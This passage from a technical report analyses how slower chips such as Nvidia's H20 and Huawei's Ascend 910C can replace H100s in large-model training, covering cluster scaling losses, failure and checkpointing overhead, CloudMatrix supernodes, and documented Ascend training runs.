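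These delays are short compared with the time today's runs spend on arithmetic. With 32 microbatches per copy, a layer in the example takes about 2.5 milliseconds to process one microbatch forward and backward, and the four all-reduces add 0.04 milliseconds of latency, or less than 2 per cent. The figures are the same for H20s, because each H20 processes a smaller microbatch more slowly.

But latency grows in operations that involve every copy. Some software arranges the chips in a ring and passes data from each to the next, so a ring of 428 takes 6.7 times as many steps as a ring of 64. Fernandez and colleagues tested the two standard communication patterns on up to 4,096 H100s. All-reduces scaled well, because Nvidia's software can use a branching tree for them instead of a ring. The operations that gather slices of the model could use only rings, and latency soon dominated their running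 time.

A larger cluster also needs more layers of switches. DeepSeek's two-layer design can connect up to 16,384 chips, enough for the 8,000 H100s in the Llama-sized run but not for the 53,000 H20s that would replace them. A third layer would connect up to 65,536 chips, but it would require five switch ports per network card instead of three, and messages between distant servers would cross two more switches.

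More layers also make it harder to keep servers that communicate heavily close together. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that assigning servers at random on a 512-GPU cluster can cause network congestion that makes training two to three times slower, and advises keeping a job's servers within one hop of each other. A job with thousands of servers cannot meet that condition, so its developer has to place the servers for each copy of the model together and let only the gradient traffic travel further.

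### Measured losses in growing clusters

Fernandez and colleagues made the most detailed public measurements of these losses, training models of one to 70 billion parameters on up to 2,048 H100s. Their main test used a seven-billion-parameter model and fully sharded data parallelism, in which each chip permanently stores only a slice of the model and gathers the full parameters as needed. Each chip processed two texts of 4,096 tokens per step, so the amount of arithmetic per chip stayed constant as the cluster grew.

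Up to 128 chips, the software could run nearly all the communication while the chips were computing. From 128 to 2,048 chips, throughput per chip fell by 37 per cent, so 16 times as many chips did ten times as much work. The chips used almost as much electricity while waiting, so average power per chip fell only from 658 to 620 watts, and work per watt fell by about a third.

Much of the loss came from how the work was divided. Adding tensor parallelism at 2,048 chips raised throughput by 53 per cent, bringing per-chip throughput to about 96 per cent of its level at 128 chips. Tensor parallelism helps because several chips share each copy of the model, so parameters are gathered within smaller groups. It also increased power draw by about 30 watts per chip.

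Utilisation fell more when the total batch was held fixed. With 32 texts in the batch, it dropped from 40 per cent on 16 chips to less than 15 per cent on 256, so 16 times as many chips did at most six times as much work. In runs on 512 to 2,048 chips, closer to the scale of real pre-training, utilisation fell by more than 30 per cent for the seven- and 70-billion-parameter models.

Well-tuned production systems lose less. *MegaScale* (2024) describes the training system of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. When its engineers increased the number of GPUs training a 175-billion-parameter model from 3,072 to 12,288, with the batch fixed at 6,144 texts, utilisation fell only from 59.1 to 55.2 per cent. Their model required about 25 times as much arithmetic per token as the seven-billion-parameter one, and their software overlapped computation with the communication needed for all three main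 kinds of parallelism.

These results allow a rough estimate for the H20. The table assumes that each doubling of the cluster reduces efficiency by the same percentage as in the measurement, and applies that reduction to a 6.7-fold increase in cluster size. It includes Meta's drop in efficiency from 43 to 41 per cent when it doubled its Llama 3 cluster.

| Basis of the estimate | Utilisation kept after a 6.7-fold increase | H20s per H100 |
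|---|---|---|
| Peak speed alone | 100% | 6.7 |
| MegaScale, fixed batch | 91% | 7.3 |
| Llama 3, 8,192 to 16,384 chips | 88% | 7.6 |
| Fernandez and colleagues, sharded data parallelism only | 73% | 9.2 |

The middle two rows probably overstate the loss. ByteDance and Meta added chips as fast as the existing ones, so each chip finished its smaller share of the work sooner and had less time to overlap communication with arithmetic. H20s don't have that problem. The test by Fernandez and colleagues is a closer match because arithmetic time per chip stayed constant, but few developers of large models would rely on sharded data parallelism alone. Seven or eight H20s per H100 is a reasonable estimate for a competent team, not counting failures.

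### Failures, checkpoints and spare servers

Most training software makes every chip wait for all the others, so one broken part can stop the whole cluster. Meta's 419 interruptions on 16,384 H100s amount to one per 51,000 chip-hours. With 6.7 times as many chips and the same failure rate per chip, an interruption would come every 28 minutes instead of every 3.1 hours. H20s may fail less often because they use less power (400 watts, according to Tom's Hardware, compared with up to 700 for an H100). But each H20 still has its own memory, cables and network connection, all of which can fail.

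Developers limit the damage by checkpointing, which means saving the state of training at intervals so that they can restart from the last save. Frequent saves take up time, while infrequent ones leave more work to repeat. If a save stops the chips for a time s, a restart takes r, and interruptions come on average every M, the best interval between saves is √(2sM), and

**share of time lost ≈ √(2s / M) + r / M**

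The share of time lost to saving progress and repeating work grows with the square root of the number of chips, while the share lost to restarting after failures grows in direct proportion to that number. In a very large cluster, faster restarts therefore reduce lost time more than faster saves do.

Saving a large model's training state can be slow. The 504-GPU cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) can write 250 gigabytes per second to storage, so saving a 405-billion-parameter model with 14 bytes of training state per parameter would take 23 seconds. Training can resume sooner if the chips first copy the state to the servers' memory and the servers then write it to storage in the background.

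With 20-second saves and five-minute restarts, a cluster of Meta's size would lose about 9 per cent of its time, and one with 6.7 times as many chips would lose about a third. With one-second saves and one-minute restarts, the smaller cluster would lose 2 per cent and the larger one 7 per cent. Good recovery software therefore matters much more to a buyer of slow chips.

Spare servers let the operator replace a broken machine and restart quickly, without waiting for a repair. The cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* uses 60 servers for training and keeps three spare. A larger cluster doesn't need a larger share of spares. If every interruption put one server out of use for a day, a cluster of 53,000 H20s would lose about 25 of its 6,600 servers daily, or 0.4 per cent, the same share as a cluster of 8,000 H100s.

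Restarts can also slow training after it resumes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* reports that warm-up after restarts lowered average utilisation from 21 to 18 per cent, a loss of about a seventh. That average counts only steps the chips ran, so it excludes downtime.

### How firmly H20 training is documented

The best-known claim about training on H20s is that the Chinese internet company Tencent used them to train Hunyuan-Large, which it released in November 2024. Hunyuan-Large is a mixture-of-experts model with 389 billion parameters, 52 billion of which it uses per token. Training it on seven trillion tokens took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, two-thirds as much as DeepSeek-V3. At 40 per cent utilisation, about 4,700 H20s could have done this in 90 days, so the claim is technically plausible.

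Tencent itself documents a smaller use of the chip for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small amount of data. In its instructions for the model, reproduced by the software directory Ecosyste.ms, Tencent describes fine-tuning as "Tested on H20" and calls for at least 32 GPUs to adjust all the parameters. The instructions do not include the names of the chips Tencent used for pre-training.

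The claim that Tencent pre-trained the model on H20s rests partly on its published code, which can show what hardware its engineers had but not which chips ran the main job. Tencent could also have used H800s. Deng reports in *Tencent can shoulder latest US tech export restrictions* that the company's president, Martin Lau, said it had enough of them to develop its Hunyuan model and had been the first to order them.

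*The H20 Problem*, from the American policy institute Institute for Progress, makes the more limited claim that Tencent installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model. Tencent could have trained that model on other chips in the same building. Fine-tuning on H20s is well documented, but pre-training of Hunyuan-Large on them is only possible and remains unconfirmed.

Older chips provide better evidence that large numbers can make up for modest speed. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph note that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on A100s, and the A100 has only 2.1 times the H20's peak arithmetic. ByteDance's 12,288 GPUs of the same generation did as much work as about 26,000 H20s would at the same utilisation.

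### How large a run slower chips can support

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also calculated how large a three-month training run can get before moving data seriously lowers utilisation, which they defined as a fall below 80 per cent of what a single GPU can sustain. For ordinary dense models on H100s, this happens at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly a hundred times the largest run when they wrote in 2024. If runs grew 4.2-fold a year, as they assumed, developers would reach 10²⁸ FLOP in about 2027. At about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, latency makes a three-month run impossible with any number of chips.

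The threshold is slightly higher for the A100, at 3 × 10²⁸, even though the A100 is a slower chip. The reason lies in how the bandwidth limit depends on the hardware. When the chips keep the weights in main memory, their equations reduce to

**bandwidth limit ∝ (network bandwidth)⁴ × (memory bandwidth)² / (arithmetic speed)⁴**

Slower arithmetic raises the limit steeply because each chip can work on much smaller pieces of the model before its links become the bottleneck. For H20s with the same network cards as H100s, the formula gives a limit of about 5 × 10³¹ FLOP, nearly 3,000 times the limit for H100s.

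Latency takes effect well before that. The corresponding limit, in multiply-and-add steps, is

**latency limit = (1 / 960) × (b × t / (L × l))²**

where b is the batch size, t the length of the run, L the number of layers and l the shortest time for one matrix multiplication and its communication. With four million tokens, three months, 100 layers and nine microseconds, this comes to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The chip's arithmetic speed does not appear in it. An H20 cluster would therefore hold its utilisation to a run about a hundred times larger than an H100 cluster could, and the final barrier near 10³¹ would be the same for both.

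The result holds but has little practical value, because nobody could build the cluster. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 90 days would take 6.5 million H100s or 43 million H20s. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also leave out failures, which they expect to be difficult but probably manageable at a million GPUs. At Meta's failure rate, a run on 43 million H20s would be interrupted every four seconds. Their figures are also uncertain. If the critical batch size grows as fast as DeepSeek's researchers found, the H100's threshold rises to about 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

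For slow chips, failures set a much lower limit than data movement does. The next table applies the checkpointing formula to 90-day runs at 40 per cent utilisation. In the table, slow recovery means 20-second saves and five-minute restarts, and fast recovery means one-second saves and one-minute restarts.

| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s | H20s | Time between H20 interruptions | Time lost with slow recovery, H100 / H20 | Time lost with fast recovery, H100 / H20 |
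|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ (DeepSeek-V3) | 1,100 | 7,200 | 7 hours | 2% / 5% | Under 1% / 1% |
| 2.4 × 10²⁵ (Llama-sized run) | 8,000 | 53,000 | 57 minutes | 5% / 19% | 1% / 4% |
| 10²⁶ | 33,000 | 217,000 | 14 minutes | 14% / 57% | 3% / 12% |
| 10²⁷ | 330,000 | 2.2 million | 84 seconds | Most / Most | 17% / Most |

For training runs of up to a few times 10²⁴ FLOP, the number of H20s needed to replace one H100 is close to the ratio of their peak speeds, even if recovery from failures is slow. With fast recovery, it stays near that ratio up to about 10²⁶ FLOP, where failures raise it from 6.7 to about 7.4. Beyond that it grows quickly, and at 10²⁷ FLOP the H20 cluster would spend most of its time restarting, while the H100 cluster could still work.

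A developer could raise this limit by letting the rest of the cluster continue when one copy of the model fails, as Decoupled DiLoCo does. The share of time lost would then depend on the number of chips running each copy instead of the size of the whole cluster. The developer might well run out of chips before reaching the limit. *The H20 Problem* puts pending orders from Chinese companies at more than 1.3 million H20s. A single developer with all of them could do about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

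## Huawei's large Ascend systems and the models trained on them

Huawei's Ascend 910C is slower than Nvidia's best chips, so Huawei compensates by using more chips, as buyers of Nvidia's H20 do. But Huawei also designs its own links between chips, and it has extended its fast links from the eight chips in a server to the 384 chips in a supernode. On paper, this system is faster than Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. The evidence that developers can train leading models on Ascend chips is weaker, though it improved during 2026.

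### How CloudMatrix 384 joins its chips

CloudMatrix 384 fills 16 racks. According to Patel and colleagues, twelve racks hold 32 chips each, and the four in the middle hold the switches that connect them. The layout is all-to-all, which means that any chip can exchange data with any other at the full speed of the scale-up links. The chips connect through switches because a separate cable for every pair would take 73,536 cables. Zuo and colleagues found that a chip loses less than 3 per cent of its bandwidth, and waits less than a microsecond longer, when it reads from a chip in another server than when it reads from one in its own server.

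Huawei needs optical links because copper does not reach far enough. The faster an electrical signal changes, the sooner it fades in a wire, and at the speeds of current scale-up links, copper works only over a metre or two. Nvidia stays within that range by packing 72 GPUs into one rack. Huawei needs more than five times as many chips to pass Nvidia's total, too many for one rack. In his 2025 keynote, Xu said copper could link two cabinets at most.

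An optical link needs a transceiver at each end to convert electrical signals to light and back. CloudMatrix 384 uses 6,912 transceivers, each rated at 400 gigabits per second. This total is consistent with the 910C link speed of 2,800 gigabits per second reported by Tom's Hardware. At that speed, each chip needs seven 400-gigabit links and therefore 14 transceivers. The 384 chips use 5,376 in all, which leaves 1,536 for the slower network that connects supernodes.

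Transceivers cost money, use power and break down more often than copper cables. Nvidia announced a similar system in 2022, with 256 H100s on shared NVLink, but never put it into production. Patel and colleagues attribute this to its cost, power use and the unreliability of so many transceivers. Huawei accepted these drawbacks because it had no faster chip to use.

### What the all-to-all layout saves

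The supernode's fast links help most with expert traffic, most of which crosses the scale-out network in an ordinary cluster. According to the earlier formula for expert parallelism, if the experts are as narrow as DeepSeek-V3's and the 910Cs run at half their peak speed, communication over a 400-gigabit network card would take about two and a half times as long as the experts' arithmetic. Over the supernode's links, it takes about a third as long as the arithmetic.

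On its H800s, DeepSeek had to limit each token to experts on at most four servers. In a supernode, all of a layer's experts would be on the same fast links, so the router could send a token to any eight of them. Tensor parallelism benefits less, because splitting each matrix among eight 910Cs takes about as much communication time, relative to computing time, as it does on eight H100s. But the eight chips no longer have to be in one server.

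The supernode also has 49 terabytes of memory, with 128 gigabytes on each of its 384 Ascend 910C chips. At 14 bytes per parameter, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters needs 22 terabytes for its weights and the running totals that guide each update. That fits in one CloudMatrix 384 with room for activations, but not in a GB200 NVL72, which has less than 14 terabytes.

Training runs on thousands of chips still need several supernodes, which exchange data over the scale-out network. Most of this data is gradients, which are the easiest kind of traffic to overlap with computation.

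### Comparing CloudMatrix 384 with the GB200 NVL72

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| Dense 16-bit peak (petaFLOP/s) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Memory (TB) | 49 | 14 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,230 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Power (kW) | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |
| Peak petaFLOP/s per kW | 0.54 | 1.24 | 0.43 |

The power figures come from Tom's Hardware and imply that Huawei's system has 2.3 times worse performance per watt than Nvidia's. Patel and colleagues estimate that it uses 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's and is 2.5 times worse in efficiency. Estimates of a whole system's power use depend on what the analyst includes, so a difference of this size is not surprising.

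The headline that Huawei had beaten Nvidia was based on comparing systems of very different sizes. A customer who wants 300 petaFLOP/s from Nvidia can buy 120 GPUs instead of 72, which would take less than two racks and about 240 kilowatts. Nvidia's system delivers two to three times as much computing per chip and per watt, and these ratios don't depend on how many chips a manufacturer counts as one system. The 910C uses less power than Nvidia's GPU, about 1.5 kilowatts against 2.0 including each chip's share of the switches and cooling, but it also does much less computation.

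These are also peak figures for 16-bit arithmetic, and no training run reaches the peak. The GB200's GPU runs twice as fast on 8-bit floating-point numbers, the format DeepSeek used for most of V3's matrix multiplication. The 910C's 8-bit mode handles only integers, which suit text generation better than training. For a developer who trains as DeepSeek did, a single NVL72 would have the higher peak, at 360 petaFLOP/s.

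### Larger supernodes, shipping and announced

CloudMatrix 384 has been in commercial use since 2025. Xu said in his keynote that Huawei had installed more than 300 of these systems for over 20 customers by September of that year. He also outlined the systems that would follow.

| System | Chips | 8-bit peak (petaFLOP/s) | Cabinets | Huawei's planned date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 950 supernode | 8,192 Ascend 950s | 8,000 | 160 | Late 2026 |
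| Atlas 950 SuperCluster | Over 500,000 Ascend 950s | 524,000 | 64 supernodes | Late 2026 |
| Atlas 960 supernode | 15,488 Ascend 960s | 30,000 | 220 | Late 2027 |
| Atlas 960 SuperCluster | About 1 million Ascend 960s | 2 million | Many supernodes | Late 2027 |

Eduardo Baptista of Reuters reported in April 2026 that Huawei said its Ascend 950 supernode clusters fully supported DeepSeek's new model, V4. So supernodes of some size were working by then. This doesn't prove that any customer has a full 8,192-chip system, and "support" here normally means running a finished model rather than training one. The Ascend training runs that a Shenzhen institute and China Telecom reported in 2026 used the older 910C. Huawei plans the Ascend 960 and the million-chip cluster for 2027 at the earliest.

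Most of the 8,192-chip supernode's gain in peak arithmetic over a CloudMatrix system comes from its larger number of chips. The same number of 910Cs, in 21 CloudMatrix systems, would have a peak of about 6,400 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits and twice that with 8-bit integers. The supernode's peak is 8,000 petaFLOP/s with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which are suitable for training. Its main improvements are that number format and its links, which are 2.5 times as fast as the 910C's and connect 21 times as many chips. In peak 8-bit arithmetic, the supernode equals about 1,640 of the GPUs in Nvidia's GB200, and Nvidia has since released newer GPUs.

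Huawei plans to build a SuperCluster by connecting 64 Atlas 950 supernodes with a scale-out network, much as other companies connect servers. The difficulty at this scale is keeping the cluster running. If Ascend chips failed as often as the H100s in Meta's Llama 3 run, a training job on a million of them would stop every three minutes.

### The training record

Reports that a model "was trained on Huawei chips" may refer to pre-training, which takes most of the computing, or only to post-training, which adjusts a pre-trained model, often on less than a thousandth as much data. A developer who only post-trains a model on Ascend chips has tested the software on a difficult model, but has not shown that thousands of chips can work together for months.

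| Model | Parameters (total / per token) | Work done on Ascend | Chips | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | 135 billion / all | Pre-training and post-training | 8,192 NPUs | Huawei, in a technical paper |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | 718 billion / 39 billion | Pre-training and post-training | About 6,000 NPUs | Huawei, in a technical paper |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion / 13 billion | An unspecified part of training | Undisclosed | Huawei, in a statement |
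| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion / 49 billion | Post-training by a third party | At least 1,000 | Shenzhen's government and a technical paper |
| Xing4.1-Preview | 285 billion / 17 billion | Pre-training and post-training | 8,192 910Cs | China Telecom, in a technical report |

The chip counts in the table may not all use the same unit, because software can treat each of a 910C's two dies as a separate NPU. One group in Shenzhen has described a cluster of eight servers as having 128 NPUs in one paper and 64 in another. Any count in the table could therefore be double the number of whole chips.

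### Huawei's Pangu models

The best-documented large pre-training run on Ascend chips is Huawei's own. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes how the company trained a dense model with 135 billion parameters on 13.2 trillion tokens, using 8,192 Ascend NPUs at over 52 per cent utilisation. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, this took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times as much as DeepSeek-V3 and a little over a quarter as much as Llama 3 405B. If each NPU was about as fast as one die of a 910C, the run would have taken 11 weeks, a normal length for a pre-training run.

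The 52 per cent utilisation is higher than Meta reached on H100s, but it doesn't show that Ascend is the better chip. Slower chips generally run closer to their peak speed, as ByteDance's did, and a dense model like Pangu Ultra is easier to run efficiently than a mixture of experts.

The run also had to remain stable. Deep models are prone to loss spikes, sudden jumps in error that can force the developer to go back to an earlier checkpoint. Huawei's researchers reported that they eliminated the spikes by changing how the model rescales the numbers that pass between its layers. This is a change to the model's design, so it would help on any chip.

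Mixture-of-experts models are a harder test. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports 30 per cent utilisation when training a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 NPUs. Huawei says the version it released uses 39 billion parameters per token and was trained on about 19 trillion tokens. These figures imply 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, a third more than for DeepSeek-V3, which is also a mixture-of-experts model.

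Huawei's engineers designed the model to suit the hardware, as DeepSeek's had done with the H800. They simulated many possible designs before training and picked a wide one, because Ascend NPUs have a lot of computing power relative to their link and memory bandwidth. The ratio of compute to memory bandwidth is not unusually high, since the 910C can perform about 240 operations per byte read from memory, fewer than the H100. The problem was more likely the link bandwidth in clusters without supernodes.

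Both papers come from Huawei, which sells the chips. Their numbers are plausible and agree with one another, but outsiders had few ways to check them in 2025. Huawei's credibility also suffered that July, when an anonymous group accused it of building a smaller model, Pangu Pro MoE, on Alibaba's Qwen instead of training it from scratch. Huawei denied this and has since become more open. TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei released the code for every training stage of its newer model, so other developers can try to reproduce its efficiency on their own Ascend clusters.

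### DeepSeek's failed run

Huawei's success with its own models did not carry over easily to other developers. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported in *DeepSeek's next AI model delayed by attempt to use Chinese chips* that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to switch to Ascend after the release of R1. DeepSeek tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's chips and ran into persistent technical problems. Huawei sent a team of engineers to DeepSeek's offices, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept working on using Ascend to serve users. The newspaper's sources said Chinese chips were less stable than Nvidia's, had slower links between chips and came with worse software.

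The report relies on unnamed people, and neither DeepSeek nor Huawei has published an account of what went wrong. But it is hard to dismiss, because DeepSeek had perhaps the most capable engineers in China for this kind of work, direct support from Huawei and a strong reason to succeed.

Huawei trained Pangu Ultra MoE on Ascend chips at about the same time that DeepSeek was unable to train its own model on them. The most likely explanation is that Huawei chose its model to suit the chips and software it already had. DeepSeek had its own architecture and years of code written for Nvidia GPUs, some of it in Nvidia's low-level instruction language. DeepSeek needed an Ascend equivalent for all of this, and a mistake in any part could spoil a training run.

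### The chips behind DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in two versions in April 2026. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them per token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to the model so that Huawei could prepare its software. According to Baptista, DeepSeek did not give American chip makers the same access.

It is much less clear which chips trained V4. DeepSeek did not disclose them, according to The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper. Huawei said that its chips did part of V4-Flash's training. The split between Huawei and Nvidia hardware is unknown, according to Quartz (2026). Huawei's statement covers only the smaller version, and "part" could mean anything from a large share of pre-training to some fine-tuning at the end. Huawei also has a commercial interest in making the claim. The statement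 makes it likely that DeepSeek had got some training to work on Ascend since its failure in 2025.

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), contains firmer evidence about one component. DeepSeek's engineers developed a finer-grained form of expert parallelism and tested it on both Nvidia GPUs and Ascend NPUs. zerofuturetech, in *DeepSeek V4*, a newsletter article about the report, gives a speed-up of 1.5 to 1.7 times on both platforms when the model generates text, and up to 1.96 times where quick responses matter most. Similar speed-ups do not prove that the two platforms perform equally well, as the newsletter claims, because two chips can each gain 60 per cent from the same software and still differ in speed by the same ratio. The test also measured inference (running a finished model), not training. It shows that DeepSeek's heaviest communication pattern works on Ascend, which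 is necessary but not sufficient for training there.

### Post-training V4-Pro in Shenzhen

In June 2026, a group in Shenzhen announced that it had post-trained V4-Pro on Ascend 910Cs. The cluster had at least 1,000 chips, according to a city government post cited by Feng (2026) in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*. Huawei worked with two local institutes, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute and one that specialises in big data, and with the city's branch of Harbin Institute of Technology. They adjusted all 1.6 trillion parameters, which takes far more memory and communication than changing only a small added set, as many post-training jobs do. *深圳国产芯片成功训练万亿级 AI 大模型* (金融界, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reported utilisation above 30 per cent.

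The Loop Area Institute's team published the details the next month in *SLAI T-Rex* (Li, Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026), reporting 34.22 per cent utilisation on V4-Pro. They started from publicly available training software, which reached only 11.67 per cent on the same hardware. Improving the software therefore helped as much as having almost three times as many chips.

Their measurements show where the time went. The chips spent 52 per cent of their working time in one training step on communication.

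| Traffic | Share of communication time | Share of all working time |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor and data parallelism | 48% | 25% |
| Pipeline parallelism | 37% | 19% |
| Expert parallelism | 15% | 8% |

Expert traffic had been the main problem on DeepSeek's H800s and had shaped the whole training system, but on the supernode it was the smallest of the three, as it should be with all-to-all links. The pipeline's share was large mainly because some stages had more work than others, which left chips waiting for earlier stages to finish.

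DeepSeek's DualPipe schedule overlaps expert traffic with computation, but it requires each chip to hold two copies of its part of the model. The Shenzhen team did not have enough spare memory for this, because each 910C die has 64 gigabytes and training already took up to 55. They instead used an interleaved schedule to reduce waiting between stages. They also split the attention matrices across two NPUs instead of four, which reduced tensor-parallel traffic, and kept the optimiser's running totals in the servers' main memory. The software fetched each portion of the totals while the chip was still updating the previous one, so the transfers added little time.

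Eliminating all the time spent on communication would have made the run only about twice as fast, so the rest of the threefold speedup had to come from the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip. Matrix multiplication was already efficient and kept its circuits busy 85 to 95 per cent of the time. V4's sparse attention, in which each token is compared with only a selection of the earlier ones, was much less efficient. Its backward pass took 17 per cent of the computing time, but the circuits for its arithmetic were active less than a tenth of that time because the data had to be fetched from scattered places in memory.

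Another large loss came from fragmentation. One step ran more than 200,000 kernels, many of which only copied numbers or converted them between formats. The team merged chains of these operations into single kernels. This made one part of the feed-forward layers almost nine times as fast in the forward pass, and several others two to four times as fast. The team also built an AI agent to rewrite kernels, test them and measure the result. The agent made one normalisation step 12 times as fast but improved sparse attention by only 9 to 24 per cent, which suggests that the chip handles that kind of irregular memory access badly.

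With these figures, the earlier equation gives a price for using 910Cs, assuming the comparison cluster of H100s runs at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Utilisation on the 910C | 910Cs per H100 | 910Cs for the Llama-sized run |
|---|---|---|
| 11.67% (public software, V4-Pro) | 4.3 | 35,000 |
| 30% (Pangu Ultra MoE) | 1.7 | 13,500 |
| 34.22% (tuned software, V4-Pro) | 1.5 | 12,000 |
| 52% (Pangu Ultra) | 1.0 | 7,800 |

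The last row overstates the 910C's performance, because Huawei reached 52 per cent with a dense model and may have used a slower chip. For the mixture-of-experts models that Chinese developers now prefer, a skilled team would probably need one and a half to two 910Cs to match one H100. A team using unmodified public software would need more than four.

*SLAI T-Rex* is weaker evidence on stability. Its main long-run test trained the smaller V4-Flash on eight servers for 800 steps, and no step failed or produced invalid numbers. But the run covered only about 840 million tokens and used roughly 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a fifty-thousandth of V3's pre-training compute. It would not reveal a fault that appears once in a million steps, or only when thousands of chips run together.

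### China Telecom's run on 8,192 chips

In November 2026, the state-owned carrier China Telecom released Xing4.1-Preview, the result of the most significant pre-training run on Ascend chips by a developer other than Huawei. *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026), an article by the technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), reports that the company trained the model from start to finish on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs with MindSpore, Huawei's training framework. China Telecom published the weights and a 32-page technical report on the choice of architecture, the methods for running a cluster of that size, and the post-training.

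Xing4.1 resembles DeepSeek's models in design. Faisal (2026), in *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips*, reports that it has 45 layers and that each token uses eight of 256 selectable experts, plus one shared expert. The developers wanted an agent that could make many model calls in a row without long delays, so they kept total parameters below 300 billion and those used per token below 20 billion.

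The model appears to be good. In the November rankings of SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, it tied for third place on agent tasks, 0.4 points behind the leader. It also came third on coding, ten points ahead of a July version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model of almost exactly the same size. A badly trained model would not do this well, though rankings on a single benchmark are only a rough guide.

Faisal calls Xing4.1 the largest openly available model trained entirely on Chinese hardware and software, but Huawei had already released Pangu Ultra MoE, which has two and a half times as many parameters. Xing4.1 differs in that a customer, China Telecom, did the pre-training on thousands of chips and published its methods. China Telecom isn't neutral, since the Chinese state owns it and wants domestic chips to succeed. Even so, Xing4.1 is the best evidence that DeepSeek's reported failure in 2025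 no longer reflects what Ascend chips can do.

The run was smaller than frontier training runs, though. With 17 billion parameters active per token, training on 15 trillion tokens would take 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of V3's total. At 35 per cent utilisation, the cluster's 8,192 910Cs could do about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, or half as much if China Telecom counted dies rather than whole chips. Even the larger figure is less than half of what Meta used for Llama 3 405B in 2024.

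Other Chinese developers are trying the same thing on a smaller or less certain scale. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reports that a growing number of laboratories are experimenting with moving the earlier phases of training to domestic chips. It covers models from the delivery company Meituan and the start-up ModelBest, among others. Huawei's dense Pangu Ultra, from early 2025, still used the most computing of any Ascend run whose size is known.

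### Which of these problems more chips can solve

A developer can make up for some of Ascend's weaknesses by adding chips. Slow arithmetic and inefficient kernels only slow training, since a kernel that takes three times as long as it should still gives the right answer. A developer with public software and 35,000 chips could finish the Llama-sized run as soon as one with tuned software and 12,000 chips. Adding chips also helps with small memory, because each chip in a larger group holds a smaller part of the model, though splitting the model further adds communication.

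This kind of substitution works only for those who can get the chips. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), a December 2026 article in the state-run Global Times, quoted the founder of MiniMax as giving his company's new model 50 points out of 100 and blaming limited computing power. For a company in that position, tuning software is more attractive than adding hardware, and AI agents that write kernels are making tuning cheaper.

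Adding chips to a cluster with slow links lowers utilisation further, because more of the traffic has to cross those links. Huawei redesigned the system to address this, and the Shenzhen measurements suggest that it succeeded for expert traffic. The remaining communication problem there came largely from how the software divided and scheduled the work.

Hardware faults become more frequent as a cluster grows, and optical links add parts that can fail. A cluster of 8,192 910Cs built from CloudMatrix systems has about 147,000 transceivers. Even if each lasted ten million hours on average (more than a thousand years), one would fail about every three days. If the average were one million hours, one would fail about every seven hours. Huawei designed its systems to detect a bad optical path within about 100 nanoseconds and switch to another without disrupting the training software. Xu said in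 his keynote that this and better components had made the links 100 times as reliable. No independent measurements confirm that figure, but China Telecom's training run would have been very difficult if links had failed often.

Adding more chips can't fix errors in the arithmetic, because every chip makes the same mistake. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) describes two such errors that the Shenzhen institute encountered when it began reinforcement learning on V4-Flash. Reinforcement learning uses one program to generate the model's answers and another to train on them, and the two have to calculate the same probabilities. On Ascend they didn't, because one program limited certain values in the feed-forward layers differently from the other, and one stored the router's correction terms less precisely. Differences this small can send a token to another expert, and they can build up until training collapses.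 The team found both faults by comparing the programs layer by layer on 16 sample texts.

Nvidia's software had such errors too, but thousands of developers have spent years finding them. Ascend has had fewer users, and each new model design brings operations that nobody has yet run on it at scale. Undiscovered errors may be why DeepSeek's attempt to train on Ascend failed in 2025. If so, the problem shrinks as more teams train on Ascend and publish their fixes. China Telecom, Huawei and the Shenzhen institute all released code or methods in the second half of 2026.

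## Reinforcement learning and serving on weaker chips

A developer needs seven or eight H20s to replace one H100 in pre-training, but one or two can be enough for generating text. Developers use much of their compute to generate text, both for users and for reinforcement learning. In each step of reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a batch of problems, a program or another model scores them, and the developer trains the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers is the same kind of work as serving users, while updating the model is ordinary training.

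### How developers divide their compute

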